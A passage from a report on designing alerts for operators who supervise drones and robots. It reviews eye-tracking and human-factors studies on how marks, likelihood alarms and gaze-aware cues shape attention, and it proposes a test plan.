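Given the British readers' loss of 32 percentage points, software that marks 90% of cancers helps readers find more cancers overall if their detection of the marked ones improves by more than about 3.6 points. If it marks 65%, as it did in that test, their detection must improve by more than 17 points. For anything the software was not built to find, such as the unarmed civilians in Chen's tank experiment, m is zero and a narrower search can only reduce detection.

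The sum treats every target as equally important and assumes that readers behave the same way when targets are rare. Half of the cases that Gommers and colleagues used contained cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, who worked on the 2012 experiments, puts the figure in North American screening at about 0.4%, and notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more as disease becomes rarer. A radiologist who almost never finds anything outside the marks has little encouragement to look there.

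A mammogram also doesn't change while the radiologist studies it, so they can return to an area they skipped and don't need to recheck one they have already searched. They can search the whole image, switch on the marks and then concentrate on those. On a live display, what an operator has seen starts to go out of date as soon as they look away. An operator who studied the map thoroughly a minute ago may not know that the ground robot has since stopped, and a vehicle that crossed the drone video during an alert may be gone when the operator looks back.

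Total coverage is therefore a reasonable measure for the radiologist, but for the operator, the longest gap between looks and how fast things change in the neglected area matter more. The radiologist also has one question to answer about each image, while the operator has to be ready for questions nobody has asked yet, such as which streets are still open when the robot needs a new route. The benefits Gommers and colleagues found are a better guide to whether an alert will help an operator judge a vehicle in the video than to whether the operator will still know where the robot is.

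## Designing alerts for people who supervise autonomous systems

Before choosing a colour or a tone, a designer needs to know what operators overlook without an alert. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) is a recent study of one person supervising many drones. Six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, wore eye-tracking glasses while they supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each worked two one-hour sessions. In the first, about 30 aircraft were in the air at a time. The second averaged 76, with a peak of 96, flying from 24 launch sites.

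The aircraft flew themselves while the pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and paused deliveries if either became a danger. The pilots spent 71% of their time looking at the four displays on air traffic, 24% on Wing's own interface, 5% on a line of weather text and almost none on a chat window. When a crewed aircraft approached during the busier session, their looks at that part of the traffic display tripled.

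Pilots were slower to notice changes in the weather. Late in each session, the researchers changed the coded weather report to show conditions that called for a pause in deliveries. In the quieter sessions, the wind rose from 12 to 22 knots, which changed "16012KT" to "17022KT" in the report. Pilots often took some time to see the update, although the researchers had told most of them roughly when to expect one. A few had still not paused deliveries more than two minutes later. This suggests that alerts would be useful for rare, important changes that pilots would otherwise notice only by reading the text. Adams and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not vary the alerts, and Wing's pilots normally use other weather tools.

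The pilots' workload, estimated from wearable sensors, was practically the same with 30 aircraft as with 76. Adams and colleagues conclude that this debunks the theory that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse. Six pilots is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, and the busier session always came second, when the pilots had more practice. They also had one main decision to make for the whole fleet, so extra aircraft added little work. Adams and colleagues rate the pilots' awareness as good to very good, but the questions used to test it were easy because they were the same every time and the right answer to those about the next few minutes was usually "no".

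Supervising more machines takes more work when each one may need its own correction. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) had 21 novices supervise three or six simulated robots. Every five seconds, one of the robots strayed from its route. In some sessions, an orange warning icon appeared beside the straying robot's name. With six robots, the icon helped people correct a straying robot about two seconds sooner, and the median number of robots that stopped completely in a session fell from two to none. With three robots, the icon helped people correct a straying robot about one second sooner but made no clear difference to how many robots stopped.

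People also found it less tiring to locate important information with the warnings. But Bahodi and colleagues do not list gaze or awareness among their measures. The participants' only job was to deal with the events that the icon marked, so the experiment could not show whether the warnings made them miss other things.

### How conspicuous a mark should be

If alerts pull attention away from the rest of the display, a softer mark might do less harm than a bright one. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022) compared a yellow box, a soft yellow glow and no mark. In virtual reality, 40 soldiers guarded an entrance. On each trial, they judged from an approaching soldier's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report a civilian who appeared in one of four windows. To imitate imperfect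 software, the researchers put the same marks on three or four harmless passers-by at a time.

Neither the box nor the glow made participants look at the approaching soldier sooner or judge him more accurately. With the box, they let him come slightly closer before deciding (25.0 metres, compared with 27.3 with the glow and 27.7 with no mark). Overall, participants reported the civilian in the window about as often with a mark as without one.

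Participants rated the glow more frustrating than no mark (45 versus 36 out of 100), and several reported eye discomfort, which the researchers think came from its flickering texture. With the glow, participants reported 81% of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at the soldier, compared with 90% of those whose appearance did not depend on where they were looking. This hints that the glow narrowed their attention, although it is one of many comparisons.

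The experiment was a weak test of the marks. The approaching soldier came from one of only four places, so participants hardly needed help finding him, and most of the marks were false. The civilian appeared on about 80% of trials and kept moving. Participants reported 72% of the civilians they never looked at directly. The results suggest that a mark does not necessarily keep people from noticing an event they expect, but provide little evidence about unexpected events.

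How an alert emphasises a reading may matter too. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (Pei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 30 men in a simulated armoured vehicle. Their awareness scores were lower when an abnormal instrument reading grew larger than when it turned red. The researchers suggest that the larger text held attention on the instruments. They call the difference significant, but they also call skilled operators' advantage over beginners significant, which their own tests did not confirm. The study is therefore weak support for using colour rather than size.

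None of these experiments varied how long the mark stayed. The closest evidence is Wu and Feit's gaze record, where the burst of attention to a yellow icon lasted about five seconds. Once the operator has responded, a mark at full strength probably adds clutter but no information. It could fade to a thin outline, which would still help the operator find the place again after an interruption. Nobody appears to have tested this on a supervisor's display.

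### Alarms that state how likely they are to be true

An ordinary alert looks the same whether the software's confidence is high or low. A likelihood alarm has two or more signals for different levels of confidence, such as red for a likely target and amber for a possible one. The operator can then drop other work for a red signal and leave an amber one until a quiet moment.

The rare-target example with 1,000 intervals of video shows how this works if the designer uses the lenient and strict thresholds together:

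| Signal | Times given | Targets present | Share with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (above the strict threshold) | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| Amber (between the thresholds) | 42 | 3 | 7% |
| None | 932 | 1 | 0.1% |

The operator now knows which alerts are worth an interruption, although the software recognises targets no better than before. Urgent interruptions fall from 68 with the lenient threshold alone to 26, and the operator can still be almost certain that no alert means no target. The danger is that operators will learn that amber alerts are nearly always false and stop checking them. They would then miss four targets instead of one, as they would with the strict threshold alone.

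Gardony and colleagues cite earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues in which showing the software's confidence reduced attentional tunnelling during computer-aided detection. They also warn that people often misread probabilities shown through visual features. Such a feature could be a glow that is blurrier for less certain targets, but their own participants disliked the glow. They suggest displaying the uncertainty next to an ordinary box instead, perhaps as a frequency. For example, an amber signal might carry the words "about 1 in 14 is a target."

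Confidence ratings also depend on how common targets are. If the designer sets the "1 in 14" label from test footage full of targets, it will make alerts seem far more reliable than they are on a quiet road. The software would need to recalculate the figure for each area of operation, or the operator would learn to ignore it.

### Displays that appear only when triggered

A window that appears only when it is needed saves space, and its sudden appearance draws the eye. But the operator can't check it at other times, and its appearance may hide a change elsewhere, as closing windows did in Durlach's experiment with map icons.

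Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces*, compared the two arrangements with 32 students in a drone flight simulator. The display had a main flight view, two maps and a window with delivery instructions, which was always visible for half of the students and appeared when something triggered it for the other half.

Students looked at the key information sooner when the window was triggered, but the paper does not report a statistical test of that difference. They did not finish sooner. In the longest task with published times, they averaged 189 seconds with the triggered window and 191 seconds with the permanent one. Workload ratings did not differ significantly either.

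The experiment doesn't establish which arrangement leads to broader scanning, because total eye movements are larger with the triggered window in the paper's results section but with the permanent one in its discussion. Zhang and colleagues also had each student do delivery tasks with a remote controller, which is a different job from supervising a fleet. A cautious designer might keep a small status indicator permanently visible and open the full details only when needed, but that compromise is an inference.

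### Alerts that respond to where the operator looks

An ordinary alert appears whether or not the operator has already seen the event. With data from an eye tracker, the software can adjust alerts to where the operator has been looking. It can withhold cues the operator doesn't seem to need, or point to places the operator has neglected. Parasuraman and colleagues switched on help after an operator's performance had dropped, whereas gaze-based alerts can help before the operator makes a mistake.

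#### Withholding a cue

In Jei and colleagues' simulated convoy mission, a cue appeared only if the participant had not looked at an important change within three seconds. Messages about the convoy and drones appeared just above the mission timeline, one of the places participants looked at most, so they would usually be near the participant's gaze. A lost communication link turned its status indicator red, and a late air strike made a red box blink on the timeline.

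The mission score was higher with the cues. Half of the score came from the convoy's remaining health, 35% from the time taken and 15% from reports of late strikes. The researchers also called participants away twice in each session and timed their first decision on returning. For complex decisions, the median time was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, but the difference could easily be due to chance. For simple decisions, it was 5 seconds with the cues and 4 without.

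These results can't show that withholding cues is a good idea, because the comparison sessions had no cues. An alert that always appeared might have helped just as much. Testing this would have required a third condition in which every important change triggered a cue, wherever the operator was looking.

Withholding a cue once the operator has looked is also risky because people can look at something without noticing it. Students in the six-dial task sometimes looked at a crossing without responding, and software that withheld the cue after every look would not have alerted them. For a dangerous event, it would be safer to withhold the cue only after the operator has both looked and responded, or to replace the strong cue with a weaker one.

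The cues also have practical drawbacks. Each one comes three seconds late by design. The researchers lost the cued sessions of two of their 25 participants because they could not calibrate the eye tracker properly. The tracker covered only one of the station's four displays, and a visual cue on that display would not help someone facing another way. Jei and colleagues have begun testing sounds to address this problem.

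#### Pointing to what the operator has neglected

*Human Strategies for Multitasking, Search, and Control Improved via Real-Time Memory Aid* (2015) describes an aid that reminded people where they had not looked, without detecting events. In a game, 42 people directed simulated firefighting robots to victims. Each robot moved in its own map panel, and the number of robots rose from 4 to 10 over seven blocks. The aid framed the panel that had gone longest without a look, and moved the frame to another panel as soon as the person looked.

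One comparison group had no frames, and the other had identical frames that moved at random. The second group matters because any moving frame might keep people alert or encourage them to shift their gaze. If the helpful frames worked better than the random ones, the benefit must have come from the information about neglect.

People with the helpful frames shifted their gaze between panels more often than either comparison group, by about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations depending on the number of robots. They also more often sent a robot straight to a victim instead of guiding it step by step. On this second measure, their advantage over people with no frames was negligible with five robots but 0.8 to 1 standard deviation with eight to ten. Taylor and colleagues reported large gains in score and faster reactions in a companion paper.

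The benefit grew with the number of robots, but the larger numbers always came later, so practice with the frames may explain some of the increase. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them, although most of the results were in the same direction. They didn't ask participants what they knew about the panels.

The frame is still one of the more promising ideas for a designer worried about operators losing situation awareness, because it broadens scanning, whereas a target alert tends to concentrate it. It also needs no target recognition, so it could draw the operator's eyes to events the software was never designed to detect.

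The rule would need changing for a workstation with different kinds of display. In the game, every panel held the same kind of task, so the longest-neglected one was usually a sensible place to look. A status panel that rarely changes doesn't need attention as often as a map. One possible rule is to estimate the chance that an area has changed since the last look:

Chance of a change = 1 − e^(−t/m)

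Here t is the time since the last look and m is the average time between changes. If the operator last looked at the map 30 seconds ago and it changes about once a minute, the chance that it has changed since then is 39%. If the operator last looked at the status panel 90 seconds ago and it changes every ten minutes, the chance is 14%. The 2015 rule would frame the status panel, while this one would frame the map. Multiplying each chance by the area's importance would bring the rule close to the SEEV model's account of where people ought to look. This version is an inference, and none of these studies tested it.

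### Predicting how much attention a highlight will take

Designers could save time by estimating a highlight's effect before recruiting study participants. Wu and Feit trained a neural network to make this estimate for their drone display. It predicts normalised saliency, the share of a group's attention that one icon receives at a given moment.

The network takes a picture of the display, a mask showing where the icon is, and a record of whether the highlight was on or off at each recent moment. The fullest version also takes the icon's readings, such as the battery level, over the same period. One part of the network extracts visual features from the picture, and another summarises the history. The final layers combine the two into a number between 0 and 1.

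A yellow icon draws far more attention just after it lights up than a few seconds later, even though it looks the same. A model needs the display's history to distinguish those moments, because it can't do so by processing each picture separately.

Wu and Feit compared their network with three older models. ITTI relies on basic visual features, SimpleNet on patterns learned from gaze data, and TASED-Net on sequences of video frames. Each maps attention over the whole screen, and the researchers calculated the icon's share from that map. The table gives the average error in percentage points of attention.

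| Model | With highlight | Without highlight |
|---|---|---|
| ITTI | 15.0 | 5.2 |
| SimpleNet | 12.6 | 4.1 |
| TASED-Net | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| New model, simpler network for the history | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| New model, transformer for the history | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| New model, transformer and icon readings | 4.7 | 3.5 |

With a highlight, the best version had less than half the error of the best older model and reproduced the sharp rise and fall. Its improvement over SimpleNet was small without a highlight. The error of 3.5 points was also large relative to the attention an unhighlighted icon received, which was seldom more than about 10%.

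The comparison favours the new model, which is given the time the highlight came on and the icon to predict. Wu and Feit do not report how the model compares with a simpler baseline, the average attention curve from earlier highlights, so it is unclear how much the neural network adds. The gaze maps they prepared for the older models covered 4,608 video frames, equivalent to only 32 six-second episodes on one display with one highlight colour.

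The model also predicts attention to only a single icon, so it can't show whether operators look less at the map or the status panel. For now, it is most useful for timing. If two highlights in different places are likely to appear within five seconds of each other, the software could delay the less urgent one until attention to the first has subsided. Wu and Feit suggest that future displays could use such predictions to adjust highlights, but they have not built one.

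### Which recommendations rest on tests

The table separates design choices that researchers have compared directly from those that are only reasonable inferences. Most of the direct comparisons used students, novices or simulated tasks.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Mark each machine that needs correcting | Tested by Bahodi and colleagues with three and six robots; more useful with six |
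| Alert operators to rare, important changes in text | Inferred from the delivery pilots' slow response to weather |
| Avoid flickering marks | Inferred from complaints about the soft glow |
| Change a reading's colour rather than its size | Tested by Pei and colleagues, with weak evidence |
| Fade a mark after the operator responds | Inferred from the short burst of attention to highlights |
| Show how likely an alert is to be true | Tested in computer-aided detection; inferred for live video with a map |
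| Keep basic status visible and open details when needed | Inferred |
| Point to the display the operator has neglected longest | Tested with 4 to 10 similar panels; inferred for mixed displays |
| Withhold a cue if the operator is already looking | Tested only against having no cues |
| Space out highlights by about five seconds | Inferred from the time attention took to recover |

### A test plan

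A designer can learn more about a particular alert and workstation by testing them together than from any of these experiments. Suppose the alert is a yellow frame around suspicious vehicles, and the operator has two video windows, a map and a status panel. Each participant should work both with the frame and without it. If the designer is considering a gaze-aware version, the test should include it as a separate condition alongside the ordinary frame.

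All participants should practise with every version until their scores stop rising. Half should then start with the alert and half without it, so that practice during the test does not favour either condition. The designer should also swap the video scenarios between conditions, because one street may be harder to search than another.

The same events should occur with and without the alert, including several that it never marks:

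| Event | Marked in the alert condition? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious vehicle that the software detects | Yes | The direct benefit of the alert |
| Suspicious vehicle that the software misses | No | Too much reliance on silence |
| Armed person on foot near a marked vehicle | No | A search that ends too early |
| Robot stopping, or an icon moving on the map | No | Less attention to the wider picture |
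| An event the briefing never mentioned, once per person | No | Neglect of the unexpected |

In tests, the software should miss vehicles and raise false alarms about as often as it will in use. At least one long session should have realistically few targets, since operators may stop checking when they almost never find anything themselves.

The surprise event is the hardest to measure because it works only once per person, so the designer has to compare different people with and without the alert. A designer would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Yeh and colleagues found for their nuclear device. In a smaller study, the surprise event can expose an obvious problem, but the main evidence has to come from the repeated unmarked events.

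#### Separate scores for targets and the wider picture

The target score should include hits, false reports and response times, calculated separately for marked and unmarked vehicles. A combined score could hide a large drop in performance on unmarked vehicles. Participants should say what each vehicle is, so that the score measures identification as well as detection.

To test whether participants are following the wider situation, the designer should use freeze probes about the map and the status panel, covering all three levels of situation awareness. Participants might have to say which street the robot is in, why it has stopped and whether the drone's battery will last until it moves again. The pauses should come at unpredictable times, some within five seconds of an alert and others well after it, with matching pauses in the sessions without alerts. The designer could then tell whether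 any loss of awareness is brief or lasting.

Participants should also press a key when they notice a change on the map. Their response times would show whether the alert slows them down, even if their average knowledge of the map stays the same.

With 50 people each answering 40 wider-picture questions in each condition, the 95% interval for the alert's effect would be about three percentage points either way. With 20 people, it would be about five. Both intervals would be wider if the alert affected some people more than others. Few organisations can spare 50 experienced operators, so a designer could run the main test with trained volunteers and then check whether a smaller group of operators shows a similar pattern.

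#### Gaze on each display

The eye tracker should cover every screen. For each area of interest, the designer should report the share of dwell time, the number of revisits and the longest gap between looks, with separate figures for periods when the operator is identifying a target and periods when they are not.

In the pilot study *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015) obtained complete gaze records from only two people, who supervised four and eight simulated vehicles. These operators gave the map 4% and 1% of their gaze while searching camera images for a target, compared with 51% and 44% at other times.

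An overall average would mix these two kinds of work. Suppose an operator gives the map 4% of their gaze while searching and 50% otherwise. If searching takes up 80% of the session, the map's overall share is about 13%. If an alert shortens the searches to 60% of the session, the share rises to about 22%, even though the operator's scanning within each kind of work has not changed. The extra time for the map is a benefit, but the alert has not broadened the search itself.

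Before collecting data, the designer should decide how large a loss of situation awareness is acceptable in exchange for identifying more targets. If the limit is five percentage points, the alert passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss is below five points. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because the interval could still include a larger loss.
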